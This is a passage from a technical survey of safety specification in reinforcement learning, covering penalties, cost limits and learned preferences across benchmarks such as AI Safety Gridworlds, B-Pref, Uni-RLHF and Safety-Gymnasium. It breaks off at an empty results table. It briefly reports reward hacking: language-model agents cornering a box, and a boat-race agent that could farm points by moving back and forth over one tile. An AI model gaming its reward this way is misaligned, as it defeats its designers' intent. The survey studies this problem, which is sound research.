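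PPO is a poor baseline for normalising returns on some tasks. In one box-pushing environment it earned 0.82, while an agent with a cost limit earned 4.35 and stayed within the limit, for a normalised return of 5.30. A cost limit can only rule out policies, so the best unconstrained policy must earn at least as much as the best constrained one. PPO was evidently far from the best unconstrained policy. If a benchmark of specifications used normalised return, a high score could mean that the specification worked well or that PPO had trained badly.

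Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) add constraints and simulated disturbances to the standard interface for reinforcement learning environments in *safe-control-gym*. They want researchers to be able to compare reinforcement learning with traditional control engineering, so they vary the controller rather than how the task is specified.

### Visible rewards and hidden scores

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built nine worlds of at most 10 by 10 cells. In several of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. Every world also has a hidden score, the performance function, which roughly encodes the intended standard. Leike and colleagues call a world a specification problem if the visible reward and the hidden score differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical. In a robustness problem, the difficulty is in earning the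 reward, for example because the test world differs from the training world.

In one specification problem, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The agent can push the box straight down, which traps the box permanently in a corner, or take a slightly longer path that pushes it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the worlds, reports a visible reward of 45 for the direct path and 43 for the longer one. The performance function deducts 10 for the cornered box, so the hidden scores are 35 and 43.

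Rewards, cost constraints and preferences can each specify this task. A penalty of more than 2 points for cornering the box makes the longer path best. A cost of 1 for cornering it, with a limit of 0, rules out the direct path. A simulated annotator that compares runs by their hidden score picks the longer path. The suite includes none of these, but a researcher could write all three in an afternoon.

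Leike and colleagues, however, wanted to find agents that behave well even when the visible reward leaves something out, and they would not count training an agent on the hidden score as progress. They accept human feedback, provided nobody gives it on the agent's behaviour in the evaluation environment. A comparison of specifications has to convey the hidden standard to every agent in some form, so it can't follow the rule against training on the hidden score. It can still keep feedback out of the evaluation environment by collecting comparisons in some layouts and testing in others.

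The hidden score also combines task performance and safety in one number. An agent that stands still in the box world for the full 100 steps does no harm, but it scores −100, below the 35 an agent gets for cornering the box. A researcher needs to record task performance and safety separately to know which one an agent failed at.

The gap between the two scores measures misbehaviour in some worlds but not in others. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents built on language models averaged 32.3 points of visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden score in the box world. The gap of 9.5 is close to the full penalty of 10, which suggests that the agents cornered the box nearly every time. In a boat race world, the visible reward was about 24 and the hidden score about 48. The difference between these two means little, because the visible reward counts points for crossing arrows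 and the hidden score counts progress around the track.

The boat race also shows what can go wrong when a reward is not potential-based. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and does not lose those points when it backs out. It can therefore earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by completing laps, though a person comparing recordings of the two would spot the difference immediately.

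Only one of the nine worlds has an explicit constraint. On a small island, the agent sees its distance to the nearest water and has a hard constraint to keep that distance above zero at all times, including while it learns. The world is a robustness problem, so its hidden score equals its reward, and Leike and colleagues report the number of steps into the water separately. The two algorithms they tested could not use the constraint, and each entered the water more than 100 times before learning to reach the goal.

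### How a simulated annotator works

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for learning from comparisons, with two tasks for walking robots and two for robot arms. A program that has the true reward makes the comparisons, because people would be too slow for testing many algorithms and nobody can look up a person's true reward function to score the results.

The program receives two clips of equal length and adds up the true reward in each. If both totals are below a skip threshold, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful. If the totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it calls the clips equal. Otherwise it prefers clip B to clip A with probability

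$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\beta\,[R_\gamma(A) - R_\gamma(B)]}}, \qquad R_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t,$$

where H is the number of steps in a clip. The constant β controls how reliably the program picks the better clip, and γ controls how much weight it gives to earlier steps. Finally, the program reverses its answer with probability ε. When β and γ are both 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When β is 0, the program guesses.

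Lee and colleagues define six annotators, changing one setting at a time so that they can isolate its effect.

| Annotator | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Picks the clip with the higher true total |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Often errs when the totals are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10 per cent of its answers |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips earn little |
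| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Calls clips with similar totals equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

These errors could seriously affect safety. Suppose touching a vase takes 5 points off the delivery robot's score. If the touch happens 10 steps before the end of the clip, the myopic annotator deducts only about 1.7 points, and at 20 steps it deducts 0.6. It would therefore prefer a clip with an early collision to one without, if the robot moved slightly faster at the end.

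The stochastic annotator's reliability also depends on the scale of the reward. It picks the better of two clips 88 per cent of the time when their rewards differ by 2 points. Rescaling the rewards so that the same clips differ by 20 points makes it almost always right, while rescaling them to differ by 0.2 points lowers its accuracy to 55 per cent. A benchmark with several tasks would have to adjust β for each one to keep the annotator equally reliable.

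Lee and colleagues found that the algorithms often did badly when the annotator gave wrong answers. On the harder walking task, though, annotators that could skip a comparison or rate both options equal were more useful than the error-free oracle, which always had to choose one.

In B-Pref, the score on walking tasks is the agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. The score on arm tasks is the success rate. B-Pref therefore compares two of the three forms, reward and preference. To make the comparison fairer, Lee and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same period of practice before training on the task. B-Pref has no separate cost, so anyone adding a cost constraint would have to decide what counts as unsafe walking.

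### Crowd workers and hand-written rewards

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, argue that scripted annotators are too unlike the crowd workers who label data in practice. They hired about 100 people with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research to label clips from existing recordings of agents, producing 30 labelled datasets that cover about 15 million steps. Each worker received a description of the task and five examples explained by experts. The researchers also mixed in clips that experts had already labelled, and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a left-turn driving task, these measures brought agreement with the experts to 98 per cent. The threshold removes careless work, but it may also remove labels from people who honestly disagree with the experts about what good driving is.

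Uni-RLHF supports five kinds of feedback. Workers can choose the better of two clips, compare them on several attributes such as speed and posture, rate a single clip as good, average or bad, mark the important objects in an image, or mark the key moments in a recording. Two of these could provide data for learning a cost. Workers could compare clips separately on speed and safety, or rate each clip in absolute terms, much like giving it a safety label. But Yuan and colleagues ran their large-scale experiments only on ordinary comparisons.

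Those experiments trained the same algorithm on the original hand-written reward, on a reward learned from a scripted annotator and on a reward learned from the crowd. The score for most tasks is the original reward, rescaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For driving, the score is the share of successful runs.

| Driving task | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
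|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The driving tasks come closest to a three-way comparison. They test both human comparisons and a hand-written reward that combines eight factors, including several fixed penalties, and lack only a cost limit. Across the three tasks, the success rate averaged 70 per cent with the hand-written reward and 71 per cent with the crowd labels, a difference too small to be meaningful with three training runs per condition. The success rate also does not measure how cautiously the car drove. Yuan and colleagues report that the model trained on human feedback drove more conservatively and followed the rules more closely, and a safety benchmark would have to include this in its score.

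On the video game Breakout, agents scored about 80 points with the original reward, 34 with crowd labels and only 3 with scripted labels, even though the scripted annotator had access to the true score. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a points total doesn't capture. For example, if no points are scored in either of two clips, a person can still see that one player is about to miss the ball, while a program that adds up points gives both clips a total of zero. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

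### What each suite supplies

| Suite | Reward | Cost or constraint | Comparisons | What a researcher could derive | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Yes | In one world of nine | No | Comparisons from the hidden score, and a cost written for each world | Visible return and hidden performance |
| Safety Gym | Yes | Cost, but no set limit | No | Fixed penalty and simulated comparisons | Return, cost and cost rate during training |
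| safe-control-gym | Yes | Yes | No | Fixed penalty and simulated comparisons | Control performance, data efficiency and safety |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Yes | Cost, with a limit of 25 in the published tests | No | Fixed penalty and simulated comparisons | Return relative to PPO, and cost relative to the limit |
| B-Pref | Yes | No | Simulated | A cost, if someone defines unsafe behaviour | Return relative to training on the true reward, or success rate |
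| Uni-RLHF | Yes | No | Human and scripted | Separate safety comparisons or ratings, with new labelling | Original task score or success rate |

None of these six suites supplies all three forms by default. Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium are probably the easiest to extend to all three, because a program can generate comparisons from their known rewards and costs. Ray and colleagues similarly recommended Safety Gym for studying agents that learn safety requirements from human data.

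### Generating all three forms from one environment

Suppose a researcher chooses one of the harder Goal environments and wants agents to reach as many goals as possible, with at most 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The cost-limited agent receives the reward, the overall cost and the limit of 25, all of which are already available.

The fixed-penalty agent also needs a weight, which the standard does not specify. A researcher could train the agent with the limit first and use the value at which its Lagrange multiplier settles, but that value can be found only by solving the constrained version of the task.

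To produce comparisons, the researcher cuts recorded runs into clips of, say, 50 steps and passes them to a simulated annotator. Suppose clip A earns a reward of 2.0 with three unsafe steps, and clip B earns 1.4 with none. An annotator that subtracts 0.1 for each unsafe step prefers A, by 1.7 to 1.4. One that subtracts 0.3 prefers B, by 1.4 to 1.1. The researcher therefore still has to choose a weight for unsafe steps, as with the fixed penalty, but now sets it in the annotator.

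Using two separate annotators, one to compare rewards and one to compare costs, would avoid the weight. The cost comparisons would need safety labels to fix the zero point, but labelling clips distorts the cost limit. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps is 1.25 per 50-step clip, so any clip with two or more unsafe steps would count as unsafe. An episode in which the robot crosses one hazard for 20 steps and has no other unsafe steps would meet the limit but contain at least one unsafe clip. Labelling whole episodes solves this, but a human annotator would have to watch recordings 20 times as long.

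B-Pref's annotator would also need changes. As written, even the oracle has a skip threshold of 0, so it discards any pair of clips in which both totals are negative. The delivery robot loses a point every second until it arrives, so the oracle would discard every pair from the middle of a run unless the researcher lowered the threshold. If 5 per cent of clips contain an unsafe step, about 90 per cent of random pairs tie with no unsafe steps in either clip, and an annotator that must name the less harmful one has to choose arbitrarily. The researcher would need to let the annotator call clips equal or choose pairs in which the costs differ.

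Safety Gym rearranges the obstacles and the goal at the start of every episode. A person might prefer one clip over another only because its goal was closer, so it would be better to compare clips that start from the same layout. The researcher would then test all three agents on layouts not used for training or comparisons, and report goals reached and unsafe steps separately.

The cost rate during training is harder to compare because an annotator can object to a collision only after seeing one. Someone has to decide whether collisions in earlier clips of another agent count towards the total.

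### What is artificial about such a test

The simulated annotator calculates its answers from the same reward and cost that the other two agents receive directly, so its answers contain no extra information and usually much less. Experiments of this kind can measure how much an agent loses by learning from comparisons instead of numbers, but they can't show whether people would have noticed something that the reward and cost formulas left out, which is one of the main reasons for asking people. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues that found high rates of disagreement between scripted and human labels, so a good result with a simulated annotator may not carry over to people.

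The costs are artificial too, since their designers needed something a computer could check at every step. In Safety-Gymnasium's robot-hand tasks, where one hand throws a ball to the other, a joint in the forefinger can turn 20 degrees either way, and the cost is 1 whenever the joint turns past 10 degrees. Software can read the angle from the simulator, but a person watching a video would struggle to tell 9 degrees from 11, so human comparisons would seem a bad way to specify this task.

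Other safety requirements are easier for a person to judge than to write as a formula. For example, a person may recognise that a robot is working too close to someone or moving in a way that would alarm them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully integrated such human-centred constraints into their suite. A benchmark that includes only easily computed costs will tend to favour agents that receive the cost directly.

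## Hand-set rewards against explicit constraints on one task

Software can compute both a reward and a cost at every step, so researchers can compare fixed penalties with cost limits without hiring annotators. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Roy and Girgis did the work as interns at the video game company Ubisoft, where a designer may want a computer-controlled character to reach a destination and behave in a particular way along the route.

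### Searching for penalty weights

In Arena, the smaller of their two environments, the character has to walk to a green tile. It earns 1 point for arriving and a little extra for getting closer. The designer also wants it to look at a marker at least 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running low on energy 99 per cent of the time. The fixed-penalty agent receives the reward

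$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - w_{\text{look}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not looking}} - w_{\text{lava}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{in lava}} - w_{\text{energy}}\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low energy}},$$

where each indicator **1** equals 1 in a step with that fault and 0 otherwise.

Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps and tested each on 1,000 episodes.

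| Requirements | Settings tried | Settings that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Those with a weight between 0.1 and 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker barely interferes with walking, so all seven agents in the first search looked at it often enough. Avoiding lava interferes much more, and most agents in the second search either walked through it too often or did badly at reaching the goal. One of the two good agents had weights of 0.10 and 2.0, and the other had weights of 0.25 and 1.0.

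Some of this decline comes from having more weights to set. If a third of the values worked for each weight, regardless of the others, 33 per cent of settings would work with one requirement, 11 per cent with two and 4 per cent with three. That would still leave about 13 good settings out of 343. Roy and colleagues attribute the complete failure partly to the way the requirements combine to narrow the range of acceptable policies.

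### Writing limits as rates

Their alternative is to give the agent the percentages themselves. Each cost is 1 at a step where a certain event happens and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability of the event multiplied by a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{event}), \qquad Z = \sum_{t} \gamma^t.$$

Dividing by Z turns a limit on total cost into a limit on how often the event happens. In a 200-step episode without discounting, for example, limiting time in lava to 1 per cent means limiting total cost to 2. During training, Roy and colleagues average the cost over a recent batch of steps.

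A designer can choose such a rate without knowing what costs are typical in the environment. By contrast, Roy and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues (2020) first had to train an agent without constraints to find a realistic range for their limits. The designer can also turn a ban into a requirement by swapping the 0s and 1s. With fixed weights, replacing a penalty with a bonus can have side effects, because an agent may prolong an episode to collect more bonuses or hurry to end it to escape penalties.

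### Meeting five limits at once

Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier. Roy and colleagues used five limits: the three requirements above, a speed limit, and a rule that the character must be on the ground at least 60 per cent of the time. They first trained agents with one limit at a time, and these agents kept to the limit and still reached the goal. When trained with all five limits together, agents learned to keep to them but failed to reach the goal.

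One reason was a safeguard in the algorithm. The multiplier for an unmet limit keeps growing, and in a test with an impossible limit this growth eventually wrecked the agent's training. Roy and colleagues therefore rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}},$$

where the algorithm adjusts a number z for each limit, and a₀ stands for the main reward. If all five values of z are 3 higher than a₀, the main reward keeps only about 1 per cent of the total weight, so the agent has little incentive to walk to the goal.

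To fix this, they add a sixth requirement that the agent reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. The multiplier for this requirement rises as long as the agent falls short. Whenever the multiplier exceeds the usual weight on the main reward, it replaces that weight, so the agent earns more for each bit of progress. They call this a bootstrap constraint. With the sixth requirement alone, agents eventually kept all five limits and reached the goal, but they learned faster with the bootstrap constraint.

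The same method worked in OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, mountains and 50 pads that launch the character into the air. Roy and colleagues imposed four limits there, lowered the required success rate to 80 per cent and trained for up to 50 million steps. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) extends the idea by specifying robot tasks entirely through constraints.

### How much search each side had

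Fixed penalties failed in all 343 attempts with three requirements, while limits succeeded with five, but Roy and colleagues never trained an agent with limits on exactly those three. The five-limit agents do show that the three-requirement task is possible, because a policy that keeps all five limits also keeps those three. However, they trained for 10 million steps instead of 3 million, and they also needed a sixth requirement, to reach the goal. Its multiplier rose while they kept missing the goal, whereas the penalised agents' reward for reaching it stayed fixed.

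The largest search used about a billion training steps, roughly a hundred times as many as one five-limit run. This comparison leaves out the work that went into the constrained method. Roy and colleagues chose how often to update the multipliers after preliminary experiments, and they used different settings in Arena and OpenWorld. A full grid is also an inefficient way to search, because a designer who saw an agent wade through lava would raise the lava penalty rather than try all the remaining settings. Each setting had only one training run, so some good settings may have performed poorly by chance.

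Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, ran a more even test outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as penalty weights and as step sizes for the multiplier in the constrained method. Fifteen step sizes brought the average to within a percentage point of 70, and none of the penalty weights did. A weight of 1 gave 54 per cent, and the next value up, 2.15, gave at least 75. That meets the requirement, but the penalised classifier that came closest to 70 per cent was only 74 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for the constrained one.

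Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. They mainly argue that a poor penalty weight changes the problem, whereas a poor step size makes training slower or less reliable. In another example, a network had to set half its parameters to zero. Repeatedly halving the range of possible penalty weights took seven training runs to achieve this, while a constrained method can do it in one. A sensible search for a penalty weight is therefore practical when there is a single requirement, though it still takes several times as much training.

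Automated search may narrow the gap when a task has more requirements. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares programs that search for good reward functions, giving each 72 candidates on walking-robot tasks and 128 on traffic-signal tasks. Both budgets fall between the 49 and 343 runs in Arena, but the programs can change the whole reward function.

Constrained methods also have sensitive settings. In tests of one version of the method in *PPO-EAL* (2026), several of five runs that differed only in their random seed exceeded a limit on a robot's torque. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) tested an agent that had to explore a small grid as evenly as possible while obeying a safety constraint. The penalty method met the constraint more often than a tuned multiplier method, and its weight could vary by several orders of magnitude without hurting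 exploration. One would expect this if the penalty applies only to violations of the limit, unlike the penalties in Arena, which apply to every step in lava.

The effect of a penalty weight can also depend on the learning algorithm. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* using GRPO, which makes several attempts from the same starting point and measures how many standard deviations each scores above or below the group's average. If every attempt misses the goal and the attempts differ only in how often the agent stepped in lava, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of the lava penalty, so penalties of 0.01 and 1 produce the same training signal. In their gridworld, a penalty of 0.01 was enough to cut lava visits almost to the minimum. When they standardised the reward and the costs separately before applying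 the weights, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

### Scoring the same behaviour by limits or by weights

Roy and colleagues gave the constrained agents the same percentages that they used to judge success. The penalised agents did not receive these percentages, and could benefit from them only through the search over weights. An agent that spent 1.1 per cent of its time in lava would fail, however well it did everything else. If the game's designer wants a 1 per cent limit, this is the right test, and the experiment shows that stating the limit is easier than finding a penalty that produces it. The counts of 2 in 49 and 0 in 343 do not measure how well fixed penalties would serve a designer who would accept slightly more time in lava for a much faster route. In his later thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Roy concludes that no single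 approach to specifying rewards suits every application.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured how much the scoring rule matters. They built heating and ventilation controllers for a competition that scores simulated buildings by a weighted sum of lost comfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). Their first controllers choose each action by predicting its effects with a model of the building. One version must keep every room's predicted temperature within a comfort band, and the others incur a fixed penalty for each degree outside it.

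| Treatment of the comfort band | Score on 30 training scenarios | Score on 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty of 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty of 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty of 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

Scores are in thousandths per step, and lower is better. A very large penalty matches the hard limit because it applies only outside the band, so raising it further does not make the controller overcautious. Of the penalties, 10,000 did best on the training scenarios, where it slightly outperformed the hard limit, but it did 3.9 per cent worse than the hard limit on the unseen buildings, where comfort was more expensive to maintain.

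Chen and colleagues then estimated the shadow price, the saving in energy and carbon for each unit of comfort given up. When they lowered the penalty from 10,000 to 3,000 on the training scenarios, the comfort loss rose by 1.47 thousandths and the weighted energy and carbon cost fell by 0.22 thousandths, a saving of about 0.15 per unit. The competition's scoring weights comfort loss at 0.6 per unit, about four times the saving, so giving up comfort worsens the overall score.

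Rescoring the same recorded runs with a lower weight on comfort changed which controller won. At a weight of 0.06, the controller with a penalty of 3,000 beat the hard-limit controller by 1.8 per cent. At a weight of 0.006, the controller with a penalty of 1,000 beat the hard-limit controller by 28 per cent.

An agent trained on a scoring rule does not always score best on it, though. Chen and colleagues also trained neural-network policies, some with the competition's weighted sum as the reward and others with an adjustable multiplier on comfort. After 3 million steps, the first kind averaged a loss of 0.0471 on the competition's own measure and the second averaged 0.0280, with only two runs of each. The adjustable multiplier never settled, reaching 61 in one run and 50 in the other, while the weighted sum kept it fixed at 1. Chen and colleagues did not try a fixed multiplier of 50, so the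 advantage may come from stronger feedback about comfort rather than from having a limit.

*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* makes a similar comparison using a more neutral score, the number of steps a team of agents takes to collect data and reach its final positions.

In this 2025 paper, agents trained with a multiplier averaged 18 steps over 30 runs, compared with 28 for agents with no penalty and 106 for those with a large penalty for failure. The comparison includes only one penalty size, so it shows that a badly chosen penalty can be worse than none, but not how a well-chosen one would perform.

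Girgis and colleagues trained a model to plan a car's path from images and text, requiring it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. They evaluated it in a simulated driving test with a different kind of score. The official score for a scene drops to zero if the car breaks any of these rules, and otherwise depends on progress, comfort and similar qualities. The table gives results on real scenes, with the reward and costs standardised separately for the weighted and constrained agents.

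| Training | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights chosen from the model's earlier behaviour | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Each rule broken in at most 1% of cases | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Official score as the reward | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |

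The agent trained with limits had the best official score, although Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights. The agent trained directly on the official score did worse than the model had done before reinforcement learning. Girgis and colleagues suggest that this is because a single violation wipes out the reward, leaving the agent with little information about what else it did well. On progress alone, the agent with equal weights ranked first and the one with limits last. Every agent in the table would fail the Arena experiment's pass-or-fail standard, because even the one trained with limits stayed on the drivable area only 93 per cent of the time.

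## Replacing a known cost function with human comparisons

In the experiments that compared penalties with limits, software computed the cost at every step. Another group of experiments uses the same environment, task reward and intended limit, but only one agent, the oracle baseline, trains on the true cost. The others train on a cost model fitted to labels on recorded runs, and the researchers score every agent on the true cost. If the training algorithm also stays the same, the gap between the oracle and another agent measures how much that agent loses by learning the constraint from labels.

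Li, Ruan and Geng ran a direct test of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, which introduces the method PbCRL. They compared it with methods including RLSF, which dates from 2024 and uses only safety labels.

### Safety labels on segments of a run

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) assume that the designer can write the reward and knows the cost limit, but can't write the cost function. In driving, for example, travel time is easy to measure, but a formula for aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking is hard to write. In their method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), software divides a run into segments. An evaluator watches the whole run and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

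RLSF learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step. One could multiply the steps' probabilities of being safe to get the probability that the segment is safe, but over a long segment the product shrinks towards zero and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on single steps. An unsafe step always gets an unsafe label, while a safe step gets a mixture, because it sometimes shares a segment with an accident. With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe approaches

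$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b},$$

where d_g is how often the step occurs in safe segments and d_b how often it occurs in unsafe ones. The step gets a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half.

Suppose the delivery robot crosses the same patch of empty floor in ten runs and touches a vase later in six of them. If each run is one segment, the patch gets an estimate of 0.4 and a cost of 1, although crossing it is harmless. With enough feedback, such errors only add cost, so an agent that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost, though it may be needlessly cautious. The errors are certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

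RLSF saves the evaluator's time by showing them only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. It converts each state into a short binary code, which similar states usually share, and treats a state as unfamiliar if its code has not appeared in a labelled run. The number of queries therefore falls as the agent encounters fewer new states, without a preset schedule. In one test, this rule produced better agents with about 1,950 queries than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty did with a budget of 2,000 each.

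Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 robot tasks, comparing its average over six training runs with the best single run of an oracle, an agent that had the true cost. RLSF reached about 80 per cent or more of the oracle's performance on seven tasks. The table shows four of the 11 tasks.

| Task | One label covers | Labels per training run | Return with RLSF | Return with true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
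| Point Circle | 500 steps | 890 | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 steps | 4,170 | 2,783 | 2,947 |
| Point Goal | 1 step | 7.9 million | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| Point Push | 1 step | 6.4 million | 2.7 | 6.0 |

On Goal and Push, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so a label on a whole run gives too little information about which step was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues therefore labelled every step on these tasks, which took millions of labels per training run. This was possible because a script with access to the true cost produced the labels. A person could plausibly provide the 890 labels for Point Circle, but not the 7.9 million for Point Goal.

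The learned cost also worked for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned it with a simple robot called Point, then used it without new labels to train Doggo, a robot that is harder to control, on the Goal task. With a cost limit of 40, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 40.9 when it trained on the true cost.

The RLSF driving tests come close to a three-way comparison of reward, cost constraint and human preference. One agent trained on a reward with fixed penalties of 1 point for leaving the road, driving backwards or drifting from the centre of the lane, and 100 for a collision. A second had an explicit cost and limit, and a third learned the cost through RLSF. The second and third broke the safety rules about equally often, and much less often than the first. But the cost also counted speeding and driving too close to other cars, which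 the penalties left out, so the first agent was judged partly on rules missing from its reward. Also, the RLSF agent learned from absolute labels on single steps rather than from comparisons.

### Correct rankings and wrong averages

PbCRL's annotator picks the lower-cost of two whole runs and labels each as within or over the limit. The standard loss for learning from these answers, by Dai and colleagues, sets the learned limit at zero.

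Li and colleagues argue that this method can rank runs correctly and still underestimate their average cost. True costs in robot tasks are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs cost far more than the rest. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterwards, so one accident can lead to several more. A comparison shows that such a run is worse than another, but not how much worse. This matters because the constraint depends on the average cost, which is affected by the size of the worst costs.

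Suppose the limit is 20 and a policy produces eight safe runs and two unsafe ones. The learned costs in this table are invented.

| | Each of eight safe runs | Each of two unsafe runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 80 | 24 |
| True cost minus the limit | −10 | 60 | 4 |
| Learned cost, standard model | −1 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Learned cost, dead zone of 1 | −1 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The policy breaks the limit. The standard model gives every safe run a negative score and every unsafe run a positive one, but the average score is negative, so training treats the policy as acceptable.

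### How the dead zone changes the loss

PbCRL changes the part of the loss that deals with unsafe runs. If ε is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, Ĉ is the learned cost and σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss on the safety labels becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\varepsilon \log \sigma(-\hat{C}) + (1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\hat{C} - \delta)\,\big].$$

The standard loss has δ = 0. A positive δ creates a dead zone just above the limit, where a learned cost is no longer high enough for an unsafe run. With δ = 1, an unsafe run has the same loss at a learned cost of 4.5 as it had at 3.5 with δ = 0. The loss also pushes costs up harder, with a gradient of size 0.12 instead of 0.05 at a learned cost of 3. Nothing changes for safe runs. In the example, raising the unsafe runs to 4.5 brings the average above zero, so the Lagrange multiplier rises and the agent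 has to become more careful.

The dead zone would be a mistake, though, if the two unsafe runs cost 40 each. The true average would then be 16, which is within the limit, but an annotator would give the same answers as before, so the model with the dead zone would reject a policy that the designer would accept. Setting δ amounts to making an assumption about how bad unsafe runs usually are.

Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same step size, their label loss gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost than the standard loss does. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier upper tail. Adding the same constant to every unsafe run's cost would also meet their definition of a heavier tail, so the proof doesn't show that the model learns how much worse the worst runs are than other unsafe runs.

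*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) assumes the task reward is known and infers a fixed penalty for each kind of violation from human judgments. People sort runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. In one navigation test, sorting 180 runs into three groups of 60 produced 10,800 comparisons between runs in different groups. The true penalties were 10 for entering one region and 100 for entering another.

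An ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats all these comparisons alike, so it doesn't capture how much worse the second region is. Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin from the preferred run's score before applying the formula, which pushes the two scores further apart. To set the margins, they assume an expert has said that the gap between bad and very bad runs is about four times the gap between good and bad ones. With these margins, the inferred penalties came much closer to the true ones. The method requires an extra judgement about relative severity, whereas PbCRL uses a fixed δ at the start of training.

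### Training the cost model in two stages

PbCRL first trains its cost model on 18,000 labelled queries about recorded runs, with δ fixed at 1. It then trains the agent on the learned cost, using a Lagrange multiplier, and periodically collects labels on the agent's latest runs. These 2,000 later queries are useful because the agent may start to behave in ways that the recorded runs didn't cover.

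During the second stage, PbCRL also adjusts δ to bring the share of runs that the cost model puts above zero closer to the share that the annotator labels unsafe. This can correct a model that classifies too many or too few runs as unsafe, but it doesn't measure severity. In the example above, the annotator would label 20 per cent of the runs unsafe whether the unsafe runs had a cost of 40 or 80.

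The loss also includes a term that favors spread-out cost estimates, because an agent learns little from costs that are nearly equal. On the Goal task, removing this term lowered the final return from 23.4 to 20.7, and making it ten times stronger than the chosen setting lowered the return to 6.5.

The recorded runs that PbCRL uses in the first stage came from an agent trained on the true cost. A laboratory without a cost function could not collect runs this way. It would need another source, perhaps an agent that ignored safety, and the results might be worse.

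### Results on six robot tasks

Li and colleagues compared four agents on Safety-Gymnasium. One, the oracle, used the true cost with a Lagrange multiplier. The other three (PbCRL, the standard Bradley–Terry cost model and RLSF) each had 20,000 queries, which a simulated annotator answered using the true cost. Each table entry gives the average return and then the average true cost over five training runs.

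| Task and cost limit | Oracle | PbCRL | Standard model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
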